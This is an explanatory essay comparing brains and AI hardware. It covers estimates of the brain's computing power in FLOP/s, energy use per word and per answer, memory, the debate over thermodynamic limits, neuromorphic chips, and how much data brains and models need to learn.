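Another approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, is to estimate the computing power that software needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scale it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this method to the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and movement, and knew from his work on robot vision that each detection takes a computer about 100 calculations. At ten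 detections per second for each fibre, a computer would need 10^9 calculations per second to match the whole retina.

The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. But besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to changes in light. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's spikes need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. These networks may be larger than the task requires, since their designers were not trying to make them as small as possible.

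For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It uses 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. For the middle estimate, Carlsmith multiplies this by 100, to 10^12 FLOP/s, because people recognise far more categories and cope better with unusual pictures. Carlsmith also assumes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing by those fractions of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

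Carlsmith describes the inputs to this calculation as "very made-up". The visual cortex does much more than label pictures. For example, its cells also respond to an animal's own movements. So it may make no sense to ask what share of its work an image classifier does. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Eric Drexler made similar comparisons with software for tasks such as speech recognition and translation, and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s. His figures depend on the same kind of guess about how much of the brain each task uses.

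### Traffic between neurons

Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, and the same may be true of brains. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) therefore compares the two by how fast they move information internally. Engineers test supercomputers on this by having them search a large random network of points and links and counting the links they follow per second, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). Nobody can run this test on a brain, but a brain is already a network, and each spike that crosses a synapse follows one link.

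Grace multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second and got 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best machine at the time, the Sequoia supercomputer, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, so her estimate for the brain ranges from roughly Sequoia's performance to about thirty times that.

To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that each had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the ratio reflects how engineers chose to build those eight machines, and AI Impacts did not investigate whether it holds for brains. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged the brain's communication capacity to be no better than that of a single V100 GPU, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

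Grace's estimate is also less independent of the mechanistic method than it looks, because both start from almost the same number of spikes at synapses. If the synapse count or the firing rate is wrong, both estimates are wrong. The main difference is that Grace then multiplies by about 500, a ratio taken from supercomputers, while Carlsmith multiplies by 1 to 100.

### The limit from Landauer's principle

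The last method looks for a ceiling. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. A memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after erasure it has one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings to shrink, so the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the cell loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins:

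1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

The brain uses about 20 joules per second. If all of that went into erasing bits, it could erase

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and returns one, so it erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, a computer using as much power as the brain could perform at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Existing circuit designs also erase bits at intermediate steps, about 512 for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

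These are limits on a computer that performs FLOPs, and the brain may work in some other way. The amount of arithmetic a task requires can also be very different from the number of bits it erases. Finding the two prime factors of a large number takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the factors contain the same information as the original number, since multiplying them gives it back. In theory, a machine could do this calculation in reversible steps and erase almost nothing. A brain that worked like this could stay within Landauer's limit and still take an enormous amount of arithmetic to imitate.

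The physicist David Wolpert doubts that reversible steps would help. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he points out that a reversible machine has to keep a record of what it did, and that erasing the record to reuse the machine cancels the energy saving. Wolpert accepted Carlsmith's figure as a rough upper bound on the brain's bit erasures, though he thought a rigorous version would take a large research project. He expected the true number to be much lower, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon. He thought anyone who claims that matching the brain takes far more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to explain how the brain could do so much computation on so little energy. But he added that imitating the brain might still take a lot of computing power, because its chemistry may directly perform operations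 that are hard to simulate in silicon.

### Enough and required

Carlsmith (2020) summarizes the longer survey in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%.

To show that a computing speed is enough to do what the brain does, one needs only one method that works at that speed, and the brain's own method is a natural candidate. Showing that the speed is required would mean ruling out every method that needs less computation, including those nobody has thought of. Studying the brain can therefore support an upper limit on the minimum speed, but it provides little evidence of how far below that limit the minimum might be. A high estimate of the brain's speed is also weak evidence that such a high speed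 is required, since the brain's method may be inefficient.

Carlsmith based his probabilities on personal judgement, not a formula. He also acknowledges that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and may have leaned toward lower figures, though some took much higher figures seriously.

### How complicated a single neuron is

The best evidence for a higher figure comes from attempts to imitate individual neurons. Besides passing signals along, dendrites can produce small spikes of their own, and the effect of one input can depend on which others arrive nearby at about the same time.

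In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues measured the complexity of a single neuron by training an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one large neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed a deep network with seven layers. One type of receptor, called NMDA, caused most of the difficulty. When the team removed its effects from the simulation, a small network with one hidden layer was enough.

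Carlsmith calculates that the deep network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would require 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range.

Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues introduced a much smaller model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, based on what is known about real neurons. It keeps a fading trace of each input and a set of internal memories that decay at different speeds, and a small network combines them. The ELM neuron reproduced the behaviour of the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters, while the deep network had needed millions.

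If a program uses each of those parameters about once per simulated millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, the ELM neuron needs roughly 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the deep network needs. The table compares the ELM neuron with other models, including Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model of spiking and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ions flow through a neuron's membrane. Neuroscientists have used both for years.

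| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial-network rule (negative sums become zero), every 10 milliseconds | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| ELM neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' deep network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |

The ELM figure is still above Carlsmith's range, but it is calculated as if every neuron were a large cortical cell with more than a thousand inputs. About four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Applying the ELM model only to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

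Neither model shows how complicated real neurons are, because both imitate a simulation that may leave things out. It is also unclear how much of a neuron's behaviour matters for thinking. Carlsmith notes that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but this does not mean a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does.

### Emulating the whole brain

The highest published figures come from work on emulation, which means copying a brain in software at a chosen level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for several levels in 2008, and AI Impacts lists the three that participants in their workshop found most plausible. A network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour 10^22, and a model that also includes their chemistry 10^25. Emulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43,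 according to Carlsmith.

The figures rise this quickly because finer models have more parts and need shorter time steps. They are for copying the brain in detail, whereas Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do its tasks. A program can do those tasks without copying the brain's molecules, just as it can do a calculator's sums without simulating its atoms. If nobody knew which parts of the brain mattered, an emulator might still have to copy everything. The high figures would then result from our ignorance about the brain and wouldn't measure how much useful computation it does.

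### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) tries to calculate how much machine thinking the world's energy supply could support. It reviews estimates of the brain's computing power from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and adopts 10^16 as a central value. Sharma attributes the spread to disagreement about what counts as an operation. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and adding processing in dendrites, then slower chemical signals and glia, raises the total by orders of magnitude. Sharma considers the central value accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

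Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate a much higher figure, 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They propose that the brain's basic unit is a "neural sphere", a ball-shaped group of neurons arranged to save energy, which stores information in long repeating patterns of spikes. Their main simulations used spheres of only five or ten neurons, so the figure for the whole brain depends on a long extrapolation from an untested theory. Their figure would put the brain at 79% of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows, which they take as support, although Wolpert expected neurons to fall far short of that limit.

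Better counts of synapses and spikes could narrow the mechanistic estimate by a factor of ten or so. But most of the gap between 10^13 and 10^25 comes from the choice of which events a model has to include, and better counts would not settle that. Researchers would need to know what the brain's circuits do, so that they could remove a detail from a model of a circuit and check whether the model still performed the circuit's function.

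### Comparison with current hardware

In 2020 a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, a tenth of the speed that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. Nvidia's Rubin chip, which entered volume production in 2026, has a rated speed of about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, according to Sharma. That speed is 50 times Carlsmith's figure and five times Sharma's central value. It would take about 125 of these chips to reach Ma and Guo's estimate and 40,000 to run Beniaguev and colleagues' network for every neuron in the brain. Emulating the brain at the chemical level, at 10^25 FLOP/s, would take 200 million.

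The rating is generous because it applies to 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Real programs also run well below the rated speed because the chip spends time waiting for data. The low precision may matter less than it seems, since most estimates of the precision of a synapse's strength range from less than one bit to about five. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be adequate.

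Supercomputer ratings usually count operations on 64-bit numbers, which take far more work than operations on shorter ones. By that measure, El Capitan, an American government machine that led the world ranking in November 2025, performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is 18 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and about enough to run Sandberg and Bostrom's network of spiking neurons.

So some digital machines probably perform at least as many operations per second as the brain, unless the brain relies on much more of its fine biological detail than most of these estimates allow for. Hardware that matches the brain's speed could run a program as capable as a brain, but somebody would still have to write or train that program.

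Good software can also make it unnecessary to match the brain's speed. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses 104 billion parameters at a time, needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second. This output is faster than most people type, and it requires about a five-hundredth of the computing speed Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a whole brain. The model cannot do everything a person can, but it evidently does not need as much computing power as a brain for many written tasks.

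The roundworm *C. elegans* is an example of the opposite case, in which the hardware is plentiful but the software is missing. Running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for all 302 of its neurons would take less than 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which an ordinary phone can supply, but nobody had managed to simulate the worm faithfully when Carlsmith wrote.

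## How much energy and memory brains and machines need

The best-known argument for the brain's superiority is that it runs on 20 watts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a typical version, calling the brain "orders of magnitude more efficient" because it achieves high-level cognition on about 20 watts, while training a large AI model consumes megawatt-hours of electricity. This compares a rate of energy use, in watts, with an amount of energy, in megawatt-hours. At 20 watts, a brain uses a megawatt-hour in a little under six years.

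Comparing only the rates at which brains and chips use energy can also mislead. An Nvidia H200 chip draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains, but if it does the work of 100 people, it uses less energy per piece of work than their brains do. A fair comparison has to count the work done and, as the same paper points out, state what it includes.

### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, measures the work in words, because so much paid work consists of explaining, summarising and sharing knowledge. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses

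20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word

The brain uses 12 joules per word at 100 words a minute and 4 joules at 300. Olin-Ammentorp took public measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips and, assuming two tokens per word, found that the models used distinctly less energy per word than people do. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, that Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized open model, used as little as 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation. That is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the 6 joules the brain uses at 200 words a minute.

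Both sides of this comparison are open to challenge. While a person talks, the brain also processes vision, maintains balance and regulates the body. Olin-Ammentorp attributes all 20 watts to the words because a brain cannot switch these other jobs off. The machine figures cover only the graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run the model. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a whole server in *Where Does the Energy Go?* and found that the GPUs accounted for only 55% to 59% of it. Fans, ordinary processors and power supplies used most of the rest, and a data centre also needs energy for cooling.

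Large commercial chatbots seem to be much closer to the brain in energy per word than Qwen 3 32B is. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy that AI tasks use. The estimates for a short chat answer differ by a factor of 100, partly because they count different equipment. Google, for example, reported 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant, but only 0.10 when counting just the active chips. Bahi settles on 0.34 watt-hours, or about 1,200 joules, for an answer of 250 to 500 tokens. At two tokens per word, that is 5 to 10 joules per word, about the same as a person talking. The figure also goes out of date quickly, since Google reported that the energy its typical prompt uses fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025.

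### Energy per synaptic operation

Olin-Ammentorp's other comparison does not depend on language. Like Carlsmith's estimate, it starts from the spikes that reach synapses. At an average of 0.7 spikes per second, the brain's synapses receive 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 spikes each second, and each spike counts as one operation. Dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt.

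In a survey of 170 AI chips, most fell below 3.5 trillion, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approached or passed that figure. If the trend continues, Olin-Ammentorp expects a digital multiplication to use no more energy than a synaptic operation within the next decade.

This treats one spike at one synapse as equal to one multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp admits is a crude simplification. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike. At that rate the brain would perform at least 350 trillion operations per second per watt, and most of the surveyed chips would perform less than a hundredth as many. The comparison per operation therefore depends on what a synapse computes, which is uncertain. The comparison per word avoids this uncertainty because it considers only output.

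### Memory

The brain's lead in memory looks more secure, at least over a single chip. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits each, a figure based on how much synapses vary in size:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 59 to 590 terabytes

The largest of the 170 chips holds 288 gigabytes, so the brain's estimated capacity is 200 to 2,000 times as large. Nobody knows how much of that capacity the brain uses. The estimate ignores other properties of a synapse that might store information, such as how readily it releases neurotransmitter.

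A data centre that links a few thousand chips can match the brain's total memory. Current models need far less. At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fit on five of the largest surveyed chips.

The greater difficulty for machines is the distance between memory and processor. A synapse stores its weight where it uses it, whereas a GPU has to fetch each weight from separate memory chips. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* estimates how much energy this would take for a network the size of the brain. Moving 10^15 bits across the three centimetres from memory to processor takes about 3,000 joules. A machine that did this 100 times a second would draw 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times as much as a brain.

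### Serving many users at once

Existing models are much smaller but have the same problem. A model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters occupies 10 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory beside the processor but only 50 megabytes in the processor's main cache, so the processor has to read nearly all the parameters from memory for every token. At the chip's top reading speed of 3.3 terabytes per second, this takes 3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about 0.02 milliseconds at 10^15 FLOP/s. The arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the time, but the chip continues to draw power.

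Companies reduce this waste by batching, which means working on many users' requests at once. The chip fetches a parameter, uses it for the next token of every user's answer, and then moves on to another parameter. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the result with a simple formula, in which b is the number of requests in the batch:

energy per token ≈ (mb + k)/b = m + k/b

Here k is the energy each step takes regardless of the number of users, mostly for moving parameters, and m is the extra energy for each user's token. Suppose k is 30 joules and m is 0.5 joules.

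| Users at once | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 61 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 |
| 60 | 1 | 2 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With one user, this machine needs ten times as much energy per word as the brain. It matches the brain's efficiency at 12 users and is three times as efficient at 60. Beyond that the gains are small, because the energy per token cannot fall below m. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for each token.

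Luo and colleagues measured a similar spread on a real server with two GPUs, running the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8-27B. When it solved mathematics problems one at a time, the whole server used about 30 joules per token, or 60 per word. When it answered a steady stream of 16 requests per second, it used 0.92 joules per token, or less than 2 per word. Per word, the server therefore used ten times as much energy as a talking person in the first case and a third as much in the second.

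An agent that fixed software bugs used even more energy, at 58 joules per token. It worked alone, had to process a growing record of its actions, and left the GPUs nearly idle while it ran tests. One bug took about 3 million joules, enough to run a brain for 41 hours.

So the machine's advantage per word depends on serving many users at the same time. A brain is efficient at a single task and responds without delay, but it cannot hold 60 conversations at once.

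### Energy per answer

Since 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Chung and colleagues compared how much energy language models used for ordinary chat and for graduate-level science questions with reasoning switched on. The average chat answer was 717 tokens long and used 184 joules, while the average science answer was 6,988 tokens long and used 4,625 joules, 25 times as much energy. A brain uses 184 joules in nine seconds and 4,625 in just under four minutes.

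The energy grew faster than the length because longer answers reduce the number of requests a chip can process together in a batch. The chip's memory has to hold intermediate results for every unfinished answer, and longer answers take up more of it. With Qwen 3 32B, the largest possible batch fell from 512 requests to 128, and each token took twice as much energy. Luo and colleagues found no such increase in energy per token, but they ran one problem at a time, so longer answers could not reduce the batch size.

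Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, isolated the effect of reasoning by running the same models with it on and off. In 44 such pairs, reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. In eight of the pairs, the model scored lower with reasoning on, partly because some runs hit a length limit before they finished.

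Spending more energy on each answer can reduce the energy used per correct answer if it makes answers more likely to be right. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives an example from a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Doubling the reasoning limit from about 2,000 tokens to 4,000 more than tripled the energy used, but the share of correct answers rose from 3% to 14%, so each correct answer took less energy.

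The AIME also allows a rough comparison with people. Contestants have three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each, and a brain uses 4 watt-hours in 12 minutes. Among the models that scored above 80%, Yang and Armour measured 1.5 to 50 watt-hours of GPU energy per correct answer. A strong contestant's brain falls near the low end of that range. Across Yang and Armour's seven benchmarks, one model with reasoning on used 27 times as much energy as another with reasoning off, and scored slightly lower.

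Bahi's typical figures for three kinds of task can be converted into brain time in the same way:

| Task | Energy | Running time of a 20-watt brain | Running time of a 100-watt body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 watt-hours | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Answer with long reasoning | 4.7 watt-hours | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 watt-hours | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

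A person who takes more than a minute to write the short answer uses more energy in their brain than the chatbot uses to produce it, and most people would take several minutes. The figure in the last row is the least certain because it comes from one analyst's own usage records.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about professional work. It compares the work of five open models with that of human experts on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. GLM 5.2, the most useful of the five, used 0.43 million joules per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time, counting only the tasks where another AI model judged its work at least as good as the expert's. In that time, a brain uses 0.12 million joules and a whole body uses 0.59 million. The model therefore used over three times as much energy as the expert's brain would have, but less than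 the expert's whole body.

GLM 5.2 saved 65% less time when compared with experts who already use AI. It used the same energy, about twice what a human body would have used in the time saved. These figures exclude the energy used to cool the data centre, and the AI judge's verdicts matched those of human experts in only 23 of the 32 comparisons that people checked.

### Raising a person and training a model

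All these figures leave out the energy it took to produce a capable brain or model. In February 2026, an interviewer at a summit in India asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about AI's electricity use. He replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. He said a person needs 20 years of life and food to become smart, and also depends on the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a human each use to answer a question, and that AI had probably already caught up by this measure.

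Olin-Ammentorp had made a similar calculation. A human body uses about 100 watts, which over 25 years comes to

100 watts × 25 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 22 megawatt-hours

A person uses about 22 million watt-hours of energy by the age of 25, which is about as much as it takes to train a language model with 10 billion parameters. Training the largest models takes billions of watt-hours, and one billion would supply about 45 people until that age. But a model trained once can serve millions of users.

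Training a model to reason also takes more energy. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 32B, an open model. In the stage where the model practises on problems and learns from its scores, the reasoning version processed 33 times as many tokens as the ordinary one. Most of the extra energy went into generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

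The human energy figure depends heavily on whether it covers the whole body or only the brain. Over Altman's 20 years, the brain alone uses 3.5 megawatt-hours and the whole body uses 17.5. Olin-Ammentorp counts the body for learning, because it gathers the experience that the brain learns from, but counts only the brain for speech. Counting the body for speech too would raise the figure from 6 joules per word to 30, and the machine in the batching example would need only two or three users to match it.

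Counting evolution makes the human energy total far larger. If those 100 billion people lived for 30 years on average, they used about 2.6 million terawatt-hours, enough to run the world's data centres for more than 6,000 years at their 2024 level. But this does little to support Altman's case, because anyone who counts that energy towards a person's total should also count it towards a machine's. The machines learned from text that some of those people wrote, and engineers with evolved brains designed the chips.

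His preferred comparison, energy per answer after training, is a reasonable way to judge how efficiently brains and machines do a task. Bahi's figure for short answers supports him, but the evidence on reasoning and agents is mixed. The comparison is a poor guide to how AI affects electricity demand, because when a model takes over an accountant's work, the accountant still uses energy to live, and the data centre's consumption is added to that.

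### How close the brain is to physical limits

Machines may keep getting more energy-efficient, but how far they could surpass the brain depends partly on how close the brain already is to the thermodynamic limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than that limit allows. Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes each step of his argument.

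By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell says this minimum applies only to switches that are infinitely slow or wrong half the time, and that a reliable switch needs about 1 electronvolt, 50 times as much. According to the reply, a reliable bit does need a higher energy barrier, but a machine could in principle recover most of that energy afterwards.

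Cannell treats synapses as analogue multipliers. To multiply with 8-bit precision, an analogue device has to average over some 100,000 electric charges, because each one is noisy. The critic answers that nothing in physics requires the multiplication to be analogue. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers using as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's analogue estimate of about 6,000 electronvolts.

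They also disagree about the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. Cannell pictures a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses roughly as much energy as a switch to pass a bit along. This model predicts the energy losses in real chips quite well. For the whole brain, it gives 0.1 to 1 watt for signalling. The synapses need about the same again, and he assumes the brain uses about 10 watts in total. According to the reply, moving a bit does not erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

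Cannell responded that he had meant only conventional computers, which cannot recover the energy they use. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" in future. Light can carry signals with very little loss, but he considers optical parts too big for the short connections inside a chip, and he considers superconducting wires impractical.

A prize contest on the question drew more than a hundred comments, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes the winning ones. Steven Byrnes pointed out that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises, the rest of the wire rises with it almost at once. The wire never holds a row of separate bits, so there is nothing to copy from tile to tile. Another contestant calculated that 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's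 lower bound was about 10. Such a cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, but if Cannell's bound were a law of physics, it would apply to the cable too. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and judged the tile model "likely invalid".

Physicists consulted for Carlsmith's project also thought the brain was far from Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near this limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. David Wolpert held a similar view, but told Open Philanthropy that the brain's huge energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has optimised it for efficiency. He added that physicists now regard reversible computing, the main way around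 Landauer's limit, as a "non-starter".

The critics have the stronger argument on the physics. Cannell could still be right in his narrower claim that engineers will struggle to beat the brain by a large factor with ordinary switches and wires. He estimates that GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits and use about 30 times as much energy as a brain for similar computing speed. Even if he is right about the components, a machine could use less energy than a brain by doing the same task in fewer operations.

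### Brain-inspired chips

Engineers have tried to copy the brain's efficiency with neuromorphic chips, which keep memory close to the processing and compute only when something happens. Riaz (2026) reports in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* that these chips had found commercial uses by 2026, most of them small and specialised. In an event camera, modelled on the retina, each pixel sends a signal only when the light falling on it changes. This saves power and avoids blur, and operators already use such cameras in space to track debris. The Australian company BrainChip sells a neuromorphic processor for cameras and sensors that must run on very little power.

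GPUs remain the default choice for almost any AI task, and Riaz expects these chips to work alongside them. None of the devices Riaz describes has come close to a brain's range of abilities on 20 watts.

Memory is a large part of the difficulty. The fast memory built next to arithmetic units takes six transistors per bit and has hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips. Storing even 59 terabytes, the low estimate of the brain's capacity, in this kind of memory would take about 3 × 10^15 transistors, the number in 140,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer to keep more memory near the arithmetic units, but even these may need external memory for large models.

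Conventional chips have adopted some of the same efficiency techniques, such as 4-bit weights and skipping multiplications by zero. Olin-Ammentorp therefore suggests that neuromorphic engineers work on dense, inexpensive memory and on chips that learn while in use, rather than compete with the chip industry to make multiplication more efficient.

Computing only when something happens saves the most energy when little is happening, as with a security camera pointed at an empty corridor all night. A data-centre GPU with a full batch of requests is busy nearly all the time, so it has much less idle time in which to save energy.

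## How brains and machines learn, and how they share what they learn

The brain's clearest advantage over digital minds is probably sample efficiency. By Mordecki's crude estimates, a large model trains on 10,000 to 100,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. Frank (2023) estimates that a 20-year-old has encountered between 30 million and 400 million words, depending on how much they read and how much the people around them talk. Even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

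Large models also know far more facts than any person, so some of their extra reading goes toward learning those facts. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) narrows the comparison to grammar. It uses BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and counts how often a model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. A small model scored 48% before training, about the same as guessing, and 74% after 3 × 10^11 tokens, which is about 2,300 times the 100 million words a child has encountered by the age of 13. The paper treats the comparison as illustrative, since children take part in conversations and the model read adult writing.

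Making models larger would help only a little. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, to the prediction errors of many language models:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget between N and D in the best way, the two fractions are nearly equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first fraction, so the second could nearly double without raising the error, and D could be about a tenth as large. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument, which a reader quotes in a comment on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. If the formula holds, a model of the current kind, whatever its size, would still need at least a thousand times as many words as a person to match its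 current performance.

### Data from the senses

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that counting words ignores most of what a child learns from. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out his calculation for a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 eyes × 10^6 nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

According to *On logic and generative AI* (2024), LeCun put a large model's training text at 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child had seen about 50 times as much data. In a newer version of the comparison, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child and the model have seen about the same amount, 10^14 bytes. LeCun now counts more text. He also assumes, according to *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, that the optic nerve carries about a megabyte per second, a twentieth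 of the earlier rate.

Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) discusses kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Their visual cortex partly rewired itself for a world where edges covered a 40-degree range of angles instead of the usual 180. Even if it adapted perfectly, it learned only log2(180/40), or about two bits, from all that visual input. LeCun considers the redundancy of video useful because a network can learn by predicting one part of it from another. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says this has proved much harder with video than with text, since nobody knows how to assign probabilities to all the possible next frames.

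People born blind provide a more direct test. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong post, estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, yet people who have never seen are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that depend on sight. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) reviews evidence that blind children learn grammar on the same timeline as sighted children and use words such as "look" and the names of colours appropriately from an early age. They know fewer words for things they can never touch, such as the moon, and in some studies they made more errors with speech sounds that are visible on the lips. If the volume of visual data explained why people need so few words, these children should have fallen far behind.

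Blind children still touch things, move around and talk to people, so this evidence doesn't show how much such experience matters. Another commenter on the post suggests that control over the data is important. People look for information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model spends most of its training on text that people produced.

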